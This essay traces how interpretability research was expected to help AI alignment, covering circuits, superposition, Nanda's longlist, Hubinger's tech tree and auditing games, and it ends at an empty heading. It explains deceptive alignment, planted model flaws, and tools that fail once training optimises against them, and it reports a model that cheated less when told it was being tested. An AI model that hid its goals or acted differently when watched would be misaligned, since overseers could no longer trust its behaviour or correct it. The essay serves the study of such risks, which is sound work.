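# Why interpretability was expected to help AI alignment: the theories of impact of 2021 and 2022

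## What reverse engineering a neural network meant, and the danger it was meant to reduce

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse engineer a trained neural network into parts and algorithms that people can understand. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, a 2024 review of the field, distinguishes it from other research on the insides of networks by its aim of specifying a network's whole computation, perhaps as explicitly as pseudocode, and by its strong motivation in AI safety. Reverse engineering a network improves safety only if someone uses the result. Researchers had written down some ideas for how to use it by 2019, and they made longer lists in 2022. A theory of impact is an account of the steps by which a line of research would lead to a better outcome, in this case a lower risk from AI.

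### Weights, features and circuits

A neural network is a large mathematical function. It turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into numbers, passes them through a series of layers and produces an output, such as a label or a prediction of the next word. Each layer consists of units called neurons. A neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and passes on the sum, often replacing it with zero if it is negative. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them over many examples to improve the output's score. Engineers write the scoring rule and the training procedure, but they don't write the algorithm that the weights end up encoding.

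Anyone with a copy of the network can read every weight, but at first this helps very little. Chris Olah, who led the Clarity team at the AI company OpenAI, explained why in his slides *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*. A weight connects two neurons, so it can't be interpreted without knowing what both neurons respond to. Olah therefore split reverse engineering into two "not at all easy" steps: understand all the neurons, then understand the weights between them.

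In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) tried to reverse engineer InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. They found neurons that respond to curves at a particular angle, and others that respond to dog heads seen from any side. A feature is a property that a network represents internally, such as a curve or a dog head. Features can concern the input, as these do, or the model's own reasoning. A circuit is a group of connected features or components that together carry out an identifiable computation.

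One circuit in InceptionV1 detects cars. A neuron in the later part of the network receives signals from window detectors and wheel detectors in earlier layers. It responds when windows appear in the upper part of its patch of the image and wheels appear in the lower part. This is a crude but workable rule for spotting a car, and a researcher can read it off the weights. Researchers can also test whether they have understood the circuit, because they should then be able to predict what will change when they edit a weight.

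In the next layer, Olah and colleagues found no pure car neuron. The car feature was spread over several neurons that mostly responded to dogs. Elsewhere in the network, a single neuron responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They called the cause superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons, so single neurons respond to unrelated things. Superposition makes the weights much harder to read, because one weight between two neurons with five meanings each stands for 25 possible connections.

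Superposition works because a feature can correspond to a direction, meaning a particular mixture of neurons, instead of a single neuron. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates the idea with three colours in two dimensions. Suppose red, green and blue are arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart. The reading for red is how far the layer's state extends along the red arrow. If only green is present, the reading is minus one half, and a neuron that replaces negative numbers with zero removes the error. If red and green are both fully present, though, the reading is one half when it should be one. Superposition causes little error as long as features are sparse, that is, rarely active together.

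In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that a network can learn this solution on its own during training. They gave a tiny network five features of unequal importance and two dimensions to store them in. When the features were usually active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five in a pentagon. Larger networks have far more room for this, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of their result carries over to real networks, but they also observed that neurons with one clean meaning seem rare in large language models. For those models, the first of Olah's two steps therefore includes finding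 the right directions without knowing in advance how many there are.

### Why good behaviour is weak evidence

The worry that drew safety researchers to this work starts from a simple fact about training: it scores what a model does, and quite different internal goals can earn the same score. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, gave the example of an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. It may have learned to seek doors, or to seek red things. Only a maze with blue doors and some other red object would tell the two apart. Inner misalignment is the case in which a trained model pursues a goal other than the one it was trained on. (Outer misalignment is a separate failure, in which the training goal itself differs from what the programmers intended.)

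A red-seeking agent isn't hiding its goal, so varied testing should expose it. Deceptive alignment is harder to detect, because a misaligned model behaves well in training to serve its own goal later. Hubinger and colleagues gave a toy example on a grid of nine squares. Training rewards the agent for reaching corner A, but the agent's own goal is to reach corner B as often as possible over five runs. Training can alter the agent only during the first two runs, and the agent knows all this. If it heads for B at once, training changes its goal to A, and it reaches B only once in the five runs. If it goes to A twice, it keeps its goal and reaches B in the remaining three runs, so it does better by appearing aligned until training stops.

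The argument depends on three conditions, each of which might not hold. The model must have a goal that extends beyond the next update of its weights, have some idea of the goal it is being selected for, and expect the threat of modification to end. Hubinger and colleagues distinguished whether these conditions are possible from whether they are likely.

Where the conditions do hold, a good test record cannot show whether a model is aligned or deceptive. In the first two runs a deceptive agent and an aligned one make the same moves, and further test runs only give the deceptive agent more chances to go to A. Tests keep their value if the model cannot tell them from real use. In 2019 the idea that a model could tell was speculation. In November 2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reported an experiment on Claude Fable 5.2, a model from the AI company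 Anthropic, using a task designed to tempt it into cheating. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt opened by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, the same line reduced cheating only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, and its author called it very tentative. It does not establish deceptive alignment, since a model can cheat selectively without any long-term goal, but it does show that the model's behaviour in a test depended on whether it had been told about the test. The pattern may not be confined to one company. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the American level within months.

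This difficulty is an example of Goodharting, in which a measure loses its value once a system is optimised to score well on it. The term comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who remarked in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives four mechanisms. In the mildest, the measure correlates imperfectly with the goal, as when a basketball coach picks players by height alone. In the second, optimisation pushes the system into extreme cases where the correlation no longer holds. In the third, the measure and the goal lack the causal connection that someone assumed. In the fourth, the adversarial version, another agent with its own goals exploits the measure. Hubinger and colleagues classed deceptive alignment as adversarial Goodharting, with performance in training as the measure and performance after release as the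 developers' goal.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguished a weak form of the law, where further optimising the measure is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, where it does harm. They proved that the outcome depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by a very large amount. An interpretability tool's reading is also a measure, so training against it could make it unreliable.

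Whether a model is pursuing a goal, in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, depends on the algorithm it runs, and two models with the same outputs may run different algorithms. A tool that could reveal the algorithm would therefore give researchers evidence they could not get from the model's behaviour.

### Olah's four routes

That appeal is not yet a plan. Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP (2023), put two different plans to Neel Nanda, a researcher who had worked with Olah at Anthropic. People might use interpretability to decide whether to release a particular model, or they might use it to build a general science of deep learning and trust that this will be useful somewhere. Nanda found the first somewhat more compelling, and said it would not surprise him if a better general science increased the risk. The choice affects what researchers work on, because judging a single model requires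 far more reliable tools than gaining general insight does. In *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, Nanda (2022) had already collected the arguments he kept hearing, because he thought it important, as an interpretability researcher, to be clearer about them. He credited several to an earlier post by Evan Hubinger. He later wavered on how much such theories help with daily research, but still preferred having several in mind to working backwards from a single fragile one.

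The earlier post was Hubinger (2019), in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. Hubinger wrote it after long exchanges with Olah, whose thinking on the subject had not really been recorded before. It gives four routes from interpretability to safety, in Olah's order of importance:

1. Auditing: before releasing a system, its developers examine what it has learned, and if they find something dangerous they throw it out and try again, which Olah called a "mulligan", a golfer's free second shot.
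2. Deliberate design: engineers who understand why their models work could build them on purpose, with a better idea of how they fail, where they now proceed by trial and error.
3. Feedback on process: training could reward a model for how it reaches an answer as well as for the answer, much as teachers ask students to show their work.
4. Microscope AI: people would train a model on data, study what it has learned and never let it act.

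Olah was mostly betting on three of these. He thought the fourth, microscope AI, was unlikely to compete with systems that act. Feedback on process came with a warning that a model might learn to look right to its inspectors without being right. Hubinger noted in passing that auditing would help as long as the model was not actively trying to deceive the tools. Olah's team was rehearsing audits with a game in which one researcher hides a flaw in a network and another looks for it, but a planted flaw does not try to avoid detection as a deceptive model would. In 2019, then, the leading argument was much better suited to the red-seeking agent than to the one waiting for training to end.

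All four routes rested on the belief that very strong interpretability is possible at all, which, by Hubinger's account, many others in AI safety did not share. Olah imagined something like running a compiler backwards, to turn a network into code that people can read. The code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a large operating system, but it would be faithful to the network. When a commenter on Hubinger's post asked what "faithful" meant, Gabriel Goh of the Clarity team gave a working definition, that the readable version should be able to replace the original with no effect on final accuracy. This demanding standard rules out the approximate explanations that most interpretability research was producing.

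Olah also expected the work to get easier for a while as models improved. He reasoned that weak models rely on muddled concepts, that stronger ones form crisp, human-like concepts, and that concepts become alien only beyond roughly human level. The evidence for this was thin, mainly that InceptionV1 had proved more readable than AlexNet, an older image classifier. Filan made the same criticism in a later review of the post, where he called tractability the strongest argument against the whole research direction.

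Olah replied that the summary was "a pretty accurate description" of his views. He credited whatever was new in them to a wider community around *Distill*, an online journal he had founded to publish this kind of research. The term "microscope AI", for instance, came from his colleague Nick Cammarata.

### What the field could do by the end of 2022

The method had worked on small parts of vision models. *Curve Circuits* (2021) describes reading the curve-detecting algorithm off InceptionV1's weights and then building artificial neurons by hand that respond much as the originals do. Work on language models, which are transformers, was less advanced. In a transformer, attention heads carry information from one word to another, and layers of ordinary neurons, called MLP layers, process it further. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) opens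 by suggesting that reverse engineering might help with explaining current safety problems, identifying new ones, and "perhaps even anticipating the safety problems ...". The paper studies models with at most two attention layers and no MLP layers, while GPT-3, a leading model at the time, had 96 of each.

Their main discovery was the induction head, an attention head that works with another in an earlier layer to continue patterns. If the text has contained A followed by B, and A appears again, the head makes B more likely. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) tracked these heads through the training of 34 transformers and found that they appear abruptly. They proposed that the heads account for most of a model's ability to learn from the text it is given. The evidence was causal in small attention-only models, where removing the heads removed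 much of that ability, but only correlational in large models. Later work has added a little causal evidence for larger models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on artificial sequences, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance without their induction heads, while a model with 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance.

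*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, November 2022) gave the most detailed result of the period, an explanation of how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". It traced the answer, Mary, to 26 attention heads. Some detect that John appears twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and a last group copies the remaining name. When the researchers disabled the copying heads, backup heads that had seemed inactive did the copying instead. The explanation covered one kind of sentence in a 12-layer model and left the MLP layers for later work. It also failed the researchers' hardest tests of completeness.

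## The lists of reasons drawn up in 2022

Nanda wrote *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* in between one and three hours and posted it on 11 March 2022. He was mostly listing uses for tools that did not exist yet. Wang and colleagues explained how GPT-2 small picks out the name Mary eight months later. Nanda announced 19 arguments but listed 20, and he credits the last to Tao Lin. That argument concerns eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of training a model to report what it knows, including facts its overseers cannot check.

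Nanda warned that he had not thought hard about the categories, that some overlapped, and that he could cut their number substantially with effort. The entries follow no obvious order. The table groups them by whether they act on a finished model, on the training that produces it, on research, or on institutions. It keeps the list's original numbering, and the last column shows how each entry ranked in a rating exercise that Nanda ran with a small discussion group.

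| Acts on | Entry | How it should lower risk | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished model | 3. Auditing | Developers check for misalignment and release the model only if they are confident it is safe | 3 |
| | 4. Auditing for deception | They look only for signs of deception, which is a lower bar | 2 |
| | 15. Microscope AI | People learn how a model does a task, then do the task themselves | 17 |
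| | 16. Training AIs to interpret other AIs | Aligned models near human level examine more powerful ones | 9 |
| Training | 7. Improving human feedback | Training rewards doing the right thing for the right reasons | 8 |
| | 8. Informed oversight | Overseers check alignment at every round of a scheme that builds stronger models from weaker ones | 5 |
| | 9. Tools in the loss function | The tool's reading becomes part of the score that training optimises | 13 |
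| | 18. Intervening on training | Developers notice misalignment before the model is able to hide it | 6 |
| | 19. Auditing a training run | They stop bad runs early and can afford more attempts | 10 |
| | 20. Eliciting latent knowledge | Training penalises models whose behaviour needs a long explanation | not rated |
| Research | 1. Force multiplier | Researchers see why a model gives misaligned answers, so experiments yield more data | 1 |
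| | 2. Predicting future systems | They find principles that still hold as models grow | 7 |
| | 6. Evidence on threat models | They look for real cases of predicted failures, such as inner misalignment | 4 |
| | 17. Forecasting discontinuities | They predict or detect sudden changes in capability or alignment | 11 |
| | 14. "Epistemic learned helplessness" | Understanding a black box must surely help somehow | 15 |
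| Institutions | 5. Cooperation | Rival developers inspect each other's systems and so trust each other more | 19 |
| | 10. Norms | People come to expect a company to interpret a system before release | 12 |
| | 11. Regulation | Regulators write better rules because audits can test compliance | 18 |
| | 12. Cultural shift, first version | A field that understands its models better also understands how they fail | 14 |
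| | 13. Cultural shift, second version | A field that expects understanding notices how little it has | 16 |

Three of the four routes Olah described in 2019 reappear almost unchanged, as auditing, improved feedback and microscope AI. His second route, designing models deliberately, appears mainly in the first of the two cultural arguments. Much of what is new concerns people other than the developers of a particular model. Even entry 6, which looks like pure research, has two sub-points of this kind: a documented case of inner misalignment might persuade sceptics to work on the problem, and a model that seemed aligned but was deceptive might help bring about a coordinated slowdown.

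Some entries were also fallbacks. Nanda included auditing for deception in case interpretability turned out to be harder than he hoped, because a researcher who can read only random bits of a model might still come across the deception. Entry 16 covers the case in which advanced models take too much labour to interpret by hand. In entry 14, Nanda asks, half-jokingly, whether anyone needs a theory of impact at all.

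### What the discussion group preferred

The participants rated only the first 19 entries out of ten, so Nanda may have added the ELK entry afterwards. The force multiplier was rated highest, followed by auditing for deception, auditing a finished model, evidence for or against threat models, and informed oversight. Cooperation between developers was rated lowest, just below regulation and microscope AI.

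Nanda described the marks as very offhand and did not expect participants to stand by them, so a small difference in rank, such as between sixth and eighth place, means nothing. The half-joking entry 14 ranked above four serious ones. All five institutional arguments ranked in the bottom eight, which is harder to dismiss, though policy specialists might well have marked them differently.

Auditing a finished model ranked third, but it was the most controversial of the highly rated entries. The disagreement that most interested Nanda was over whether to use interpretability tools after training or during it. He favoured auditing, and doubted that a tool would keep working once it was part of the training score. Others in the group preferred to use the tools during training. They hoped this would steer the process away from deceptive models before any model became skilled enough to beat the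 tools.

This dispute is partly about how good the tools would have to be. The longlist doesn't address that systematically, and a use can look attractive even if it depends on a tool that nobody can build.

### Best cases for the tools

Others soon extended the list. *Another list of theories of impact for interpretability* appeared on 13 April 2022. On 12 May, in *Interpretability's Alignment-Solving Potential*, Murphy (2022) imagined seven scenarios in which interpretability research goes very well and asked what each would do for alignment. The scenarios are ordered roughly from most ambitious to most attainable. In the first, researchers can fully understand any neural network in a reasonably short time. In the second, they can reliably detect whether a model is running an optimisation process of its own and identify its goal precisely.

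Murphy judged the scenarios on outer alignment, inner alignment, training competitiveness and performance competitiveness. Training competitiveness is whether a developer with a reasonable lead could use the procedure without losing that lead, and performance competitiveness is whether the resulting system could do the jobs that people want advanced AI to do. The scenarios mostly helped with inner alignment. Their benefits for outer alignment and performance were usually indirect. A proposal might have a good training goal but no way to ensure that the model adopts it, and better interpretability tools would provide one. The effect on training competitiveness was mixed, since the tools can catch a bad training run early but also use computing power.

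On this view, interpretability is never a complete solution, because it must always be paired with another proposal. Murphy still thought it was probably necessary, or at least very valuable, and pointed out that all 11 proposals in Hubinger's 2020 survey relied on transparency tools. The scenarios are best cases by design, so they show how valuable success would be but not how likely it is. Murphy acknowledged that even a lie detector for AI that was right 99% of the time might leave too much risk, given the stakes.

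### Hubinger's tech tree

In June, *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (Hubinger, 2022) gave the most systematic account of what the tools must do, dividing the problem into eight levels. In strategy games, a tech tree is a chart of which inventions a player needs before attempting others. Hubinger could imagine feeling good about humanity's chances only if developers had powerful tools for seeing what their models were doing during training. Without that feedback, he argued, they would have to get a model's internal structure right on the first try, and he was very sceptical that people could do that with almost anything.

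His levels combine three distinctions, and the one that later writers needed most is between best-case and worst-case transparency. Best-case transparency means understanding some things about a model, while worst-case transparency means being able to rule out having missed anything important. A best-case question is about what a particular part of the model does, and Wang and colleagues answered a question of this sort about GPT-2 small. A worst-case question is about the whole model, for instance whether any part of it contains a plan to deceive its developers. Deceptive alignment is an especially hard case, because a deceptive model may misbehave only in situations that its developers cannot simulate. They would have to recognise deceptive alignment from the model's internals, without an input that makes the model misbehave.

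Researchers can use an interpretability tool to inspect a finished model, to follow how training produced it, or to train the model on the tool's readings. The last use requires a tool that is robust to training, meaning that it stays accurate when the model is trained on its readings. Hubinger's example is a tool that indicates that a model cares about gold coins. If developers penalize that reading during training and the tool is robust, they get a model that does not care about gold coins. With a tool that isn't robust, they may get a model that still cares about them but no longer appears to, which is an example of Goodhart's law.

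Finally, Hubinger separated deceptively aligned models from all others, including those that are merely able to lie to people. Together the distinctions give this grid, in which X stands for any property of concern:

| | Inspect the finished model | Follow its training | Train on the tool's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Best case** | 1. What does this part do? | 2. Why did this part develop? | 3. Can training give a part some property without fooling the tool? |
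| **Worst case, model not deceptive** | 4. Is X anywhere in the model? | 5. Why did X develop? | 6. Can training keep X out of the whole model? |
| **Worst case, deceptive model** | (included in 7) | 7. Can researchers detect deception that is trying to evade them? | 8. Can they train it away? |

Hubinger regarded level 1 as necessary for everything else, because researchers who have never understood one part of a model properly can easily fool themselves about the whole. He also thought it was the most tractable level, since the only obstacle he saw was scale. More people using existing methods might be enough to understand the parts of a few important models, but doing this quickly for any model would need substantial automation. For level 2, he could cite Olsson and colleagues' discovery that induction heads appear abruptly in training.

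He could cite essentially nothing for level 3. He expected it to depend on level 2, because someone who knows why training changed a weight can tell whether the change made the model more readable or exploited a flaw in the tool. As a first experiment, he suggested taking a measurement associated with attention heads that copy text, training a small model until every head counts as a copying head by that measurement, and then checking whether the heads do nothing but copy.

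At level 4, researchers could determine whether a model knows a given fact, which Hubinger noted might solve ELK. The tool would have to work only on models that ordinary training produces and that are not trying to evade it. Level 5 adds an explanation of how the property arose. Neither level provides a way to fix what the tool finds, so Hubinger would start to think a solution to alignment was solidly within reach only at level 6.

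Hubinger put the tipping point at level 6, whose tools don't work on deceptive models, but he proposed using them to check for a precursor to deception. If deception requires planning far ahead, developers could prevent it by using the tools to keep a model's planning horizon short throughout training. The plan fails if deception can arise without the precursor, and Hubinger conceded that even a model with a short horizon might cooperate with later versions of itself in a way that resembles long-term planning.

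Hubinger judged level 7 harder than level 6 because the tool has to withstand a model that may be as intelligent as a person. At level 6 it has to withstand gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights in small steps, which he considered a simple process that researchers could come to understand. Against this, he noted that gradient descent has more direct access to the weights than the model does, and that training uses far more computing power than running the model. He expected to be wrong about parts of the tree. He also expected researchers to solve parts of several levels at once rather than progress in eight separate steps.

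A level 4 tool gives reliable answers about models that are not deceptive. To know whether its answer about a particular model is reliable, a developer must already know that the model is not deceptive, and finding that out is a level 7 problem. A clean result from a level 4 tool therefore cannot show on its own that the model is not deceptive, whatever the exact ranking of the tree's levels.

### Which uses need complete understanding

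*How interpretability can be impactful*, posted on 18 July 2022, examines what interpretability tools must reveal about a model for many of Nanda's entries, how cheap and reliable the tools must be, and how much they may reduce the model's performance. It calls Hubinger's best-case and worst-case transparency "partial" and "comprehensive".

An audit of a finished model takes few resources because it happens only once, but the tools must be comprehensive, since the misalignment could be in any part of the model. If the model may be deceptive, they must also be almost perfectly reliable. The tools can be less reliable if they are used repeatedly during training, because they may catch deception before the model can hide it, but they must still provide much the same understanding of the model. Putting the tools into the loss function, the score that training tries to reduce, can push unwanted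 reasoning into any part of the model they don't cover. Microscope AI might require less of the tools if networks are modular enough for researchers to find and examine only the parts that could carry out optimisation, which the post treats as an open question.

Other entries can be useful with only partial understanding. A researcher who works out why a model gave one misaligned answer has learnt something useful, even without understanding the rest of the model. This is the force multiplier, which Hubinger named as a benefit of level 1 even though he thought level 1 did little to solve alignment directly. Similarly, a single well-understood case of inner misalignment would support a threat model by showing that the failure can happen, though evidence against a threat model is much harder to find.

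The same asymmetry applies to auditing for deception, which the discussion group ranked second. Nanda called it a much lower bar than a full audit, and this is right if the aim is to catch some deceptive models. A partial tool is enough when it finds deception. When it finds nothing, there may still be deception in a part that nobody has read, or in the interaction of parts that researchers understand separately, so clearing a model requires worst-case transparency. Of the group's five favourites, two (the force multiplier and the search for evidence) clearly benefit from partial progress, and auditing for deception does so only when it finds something. The other two, auditing and informed oversight, need far more complete tools if people are to rely on a favourable result.

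*Impact stories for model internals*, a successor to Nanda's list written for a workshop in the summer of 2023, argues that finding a dangerous capability is valuable even if the method is a hack, but that a search that finds nothing is reassuring only if it was extremely thorough. The post also distinguishes how much of the model a method must cover from how much a person must understand, which the 2022 lists had tended to conflate. Deciding whether a model plans ahead probably requires human understanding, but finding inputs that make it misbehave may not, and ELK may not either. Methods that read a model's internals without explaining them to anyone might therefore be enough for some uses on the lists, which weakens the case for reverse engineering in particular.

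The workshop's participants were most excited about auditing, ELK, general scientific understanding, removing knowledge from models, and detecting when a model reaches an answer by an unusual mechanism. They had chosen to attend a session on model internals, so their enthusiasm is poor evidence of what researchers in general believed. It does show that auditing still had supporters after a year in which people had described in detail what it would require.

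### Nanda's second look

In a later review of his post, Nanda said it was not the best or most robust he could have written and that some of the theories were much more important than others, but he was very satisfied with the result of a few hours' work. He thought the list's main point, that interpretability could help in many different ways, basically held up. By then *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability* (2023), which began as a critique of the list, had attacked it at length, and Nanda largely agreed with the replies by the safety researchers Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) still cites the list.

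By 2025, Nanda had become more guarded about auditing, the use he had defended in the discussion group. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, he argued that superposition and the errors of the best available tools rule out very confident conclusions, even about models that cannot deliberately hide their thoughts. He still wanted interpretability to be part of a portfolio of safeguards.

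## Auditing a trained model before release

Auditing was Olah's first choice among the uses of interpretability. It gives developers a second chance if a finished model turns out to be flawed, and it doesn't require them to change how they train. According to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, developers would ideally keep auditing as they build more capable systems, rather than only once before release, so that they find problems early.

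Nanda's *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* gives a further reason to leave the tools out of training. Ordinary training gives a model no feedback on how it represents its thoughts internally, so even a model whose outputs reveal nothing may not have disguised its reasoning from someone who can read its internals. Nanda wrote that if sophisticated aliens were reading his mind, he would have no clue how to think deceptive thoughts that evaded their tools. A reader objected that a very capable model under human inspection is more like an adult whose mind is being read by five-year-olds. Nanda's comparison is the better one as long as the model has little information about the tools, and training on the tools' readings is the most direct way to give it that information.

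An audit reduces risk only if the tools detect the flaw, the developers believe the result and hold the model back, and whatever happens next is safer than a release would have been. Most of the research has gone into detection.

### The auditing game

Olah wanted detection to depend less on luck, so his team measured its progress with a game in which one researcher hid a flaw in an image classifier and an auditor tried to find it. For example, the researcher might alter a network so that it labelled pictures containing both dogs and cats as rifles. The auditor received only the altered network and had to use interpretability tools to work out exactly what had changed, without looking at the pictures it mislabelled. Olah hoped that auditors who could reliably win this game would also catch real alignment problems more reliably. Hubinger reported no results in his account of the game, and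 Filan asked in a later review of it how the auditors had done.

In August 2021 Hubinger adapted the game to language models in *Automating Auditing*, a proposal he wrote for Redwood Research, then a new alignment organisation. He thought that progress on this game tracked what he cared about more closely than any other current goal in interpretability. His version has three players:

| Player | Task | Information |
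|---|---|---|
| Judge | Specifies how the model should behave, then scores the auditor's report | Everything |
| Attacker | Alters a model so that it breaks the specification as badly as possible without the auditor noticing | Everything, including the auditor's plans |
| Auditor | Describes how the model breaks the specification | The specification and the altered model's internals, but not its training data, the method of attack or the original model |

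The specification can be as basic as completing text the way an average person on the internet would. The attacker will usually fine-tune an existing model (train it further on chosen data) or edit its weights by hand.

The hardest rule to settle was whether the auditor could run the model to see what it does. Hubinger was most worried about flaws that nobody can trigger in a test, and a ban on testing would imitate that situation. He preferred to allow tests, so that interpretability tools would have to prove useful, and to require the attacker to plant something that tests would miss. If attackers found this too hard, the auditor could be limited to text from one source, such as Reddit, while the attack affected the model only on other text. Auditors could also train their own model for comparison, but they could not see the model the attacker had started from.

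The judge's score depends on how much of the flaw the auditor describes. In one of Hubinger's examples, the attacker fine-tunes a model on media from one side of politics, and the auditor reports only that the model produces text about politics too often, which earns a medium-low score. In another, the attacker tries to remove all mention of transformer language models from the training data. The auditor notices that the model does badly on Wikipedia's page about machine learning, inspects its stored knowledge, and reports that it lacks knowledge of what a transformer is, although it can still explain BERT, a well-known transformer. The attacker had meant to remove more than that, but the auditor scores highly because the report accurately describes the resulting model.

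A reader asked Hubinger about false positives. Any language model differs from an average writer in many ways, and an auditor might report that this one doesn't know a paperclip is bigger than a staple when the attacker had changed something else. Hubinger suggested three remedies, ideally used together. The attacker can make a change larger than any flaw the model already had. The judge can write a more rigorous specification, for instance by adding a reference model that the auditor can sample from but not look inside. Otherwise the auditor has to get better, since there is a right answer about which behaviour ordinary training on web text would not have produced.

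None of these remedies addresses false alarms about sound models. In Hubinger's game the attacker has always altered the model, so "nothing is wrong" is never the correct report. Before a real release that report will often be correct, and an auditor who finds fault with every model can't help the developer decide whether to release one.

### Automating the auditor

The most ambitious part of the proposal was to replace the human auditor with a language model that takes another model as input and describes what is wrong with it. Hubinger thought this was feasible with the machine learning of 2021. He would have started with tools to assist human auditors, such as models that describe what individual neurons do.

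A fully automated auditor needs some way to take in the model it is examining. Showing it samples of the model's text would be easy but would miss most clever attacks. Engineers could instead encode the weights as special symbols that the auditor learns to read, starting with only the most important neurons to keep the input manageable. They would train the auditor first on pairs of attacks and correct reports, then, once its reports were reasonable, on scores from human judges. Because a large collection of fine-tuned models would be expensive to produce, some of the attacks might be direct edits to the weights. An auditor could detect those edits by memorising what the unedited weights look like, but this shortcut would be easy to spot because the auditor would fail on a model that an attacker had fine-tuned.

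Rohin Shah, who reviewed the proposal for his *Alignment Newsletter*, liked the game as a way to construct benchmarks but thought the capabilities of the time were not enough to build an automated auditor that could beat a human attacker. Another reader asked how anyone would know if the project had failed, since researchers could always say that it might succeed with ten times more computing power. Hubinger answered that researchers would presumably also say which attacks were too hard, which would be worth knowing.

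Hubinger was very pessimistic about detecting a deceptive model once training had produced it. He wanted the automated auditor mainly as practice for using the tools to train models to be transparent. He added that the auditor would be just as useful to people who, like Olah, preferred to keep interpretability as an independent check.

Entry 16 on Nanda's list describes a related hope, that aligned AIs near human level would examine more powerful models. Developers would first have to establish that the auditing AI is aligned, because a deceptive auditor could approve any model. The auditor would also be weaker than the models it examines, which again raises the problem of a weaker overseer judging a stronger system. The hope looks more realistic if each model is only slightly stronger than its auditor and people can check a good sample of the findings themselves.

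### When finding a flaw lowers risk

In a 2022 comment on Nanda's list, Shah questioned whether auditing a finished model would achieve much, even with good tools. If the model is fine, he argued, it would have been fine without the audit. If the model would kill people, its developer doesn't release it, but someone else destroys the world instead. Shah meant that another lab would do this by accident, while trying the same approach without the tools or without enough care to use them.

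Shah thought an audit could still matter if it helped the developer convince everyone else of the danger. That would give alignment researchers more time, or even lead to an agreement not to build such systems. For this to work, people must have been uncertain about the risk beforehand, the tools must produce evidence that convinces most of them, and the extra time must make the difference. Shah was sceptical about global coordination, especially as powerful systems become cheaper to build. Using interpretability during training requires only that training without the tools would have led to deception and that training with them gets rid of it. He acknowledged that the probabilities of these conditions matter as well as their number. He also thought developers could do both, using another method during training and keeping mechanistic interpretability for an audit at the end. If forced to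 choose one, he would have used interpretability during training.

One commenter questioned the value of retraining after a failed audit, arguing that the results of different attempts are not independent. A developer who gets a bad result and doesn't understand why should expect another. Audits would then be quality control for developers who already have good reason to be confident, and would offer little to those of middling skill. Another commenter, more hopeful, thought every major lab might use the tools if they were widely available. A lab with a considerable lead would have time to try again after a failed audit, and if it reported that a certain training method kept producing unsafe models, other labs might take the warning seriously. Shah said he thought he agreed. A third commenter doubted that developers would act on an audit unless it revealed a clear and workable plan to kill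 many people, and worried that they might train against the tool until the warning went away.

In March 2023 Shah added a correction saying that his comment had undersold auditing. He reasoned that if people know a lab audits its models deeply, they worry less that it will release something dangerous and have less reason to race to beat it. He had no strong opinion about what would happen in practice. The correction fills a gap in his original argument because this benefit exists even when the model turns out to be fine.

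In June 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about AI risk for about two decades, pointed out that knowing that a moderately strong system is planning to kill people does not show anyone how to build a stronger system that isn't. Even without competitors, a careful developer may know exactly why it refused to run one model but not how to build the next one safely.

The benefit of an audit depends on what happens after it detects misalignment, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose that a model has a 0.2 chance of being misaligned, that the audit detects misalignment with probability 0.8, and that detection leads to a safe outcome with probability 0.5. The audit then reduces the risk by 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.08, from 0.2 to 0.12. Perfect tools would increase that reduction only to 0.1. If detection never leads to a safe outcome, the audit removes no risk, however good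 the tools are.

The argument about coin tosses concerns the size of that last figure. Suppose, again for illustration, that the developer keeps training new models until one passes, that the audit never flags a sound model, and that no competitor interferes. Each misaligned model has a 0.2 chance of passing. If each model also has an independent 0.2 chance of being misaligned, then 0.8 of all models are sound and pass, while 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 are misaligned and pass. The chance that the released model is misaligned is 0.04 / 0.84, or about 0.05. Now suppose instead that there is a 0.2 chance that the training method produces a misaligned model every time. If it does, the developer will keep training misaligned models until one passes, and then release it. The audit delays that release but leaves the risk at 0.2.

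A second try is therefore much more useful if the audit also shows what went wrong. Interpretability might do this better than ordinary testing, since it could locate the cause of a failure, but progress has been slow. Barez (2026) writes in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* that current methods "rarely connect understanding to action". Barez proposes a system that would let experts in other fields question a model about its behaviour, get explanations in their own terms and order targeted corrections, with predictions of their side effects. The paper is a research agenda and does not yet report results.

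### Games with real auditors

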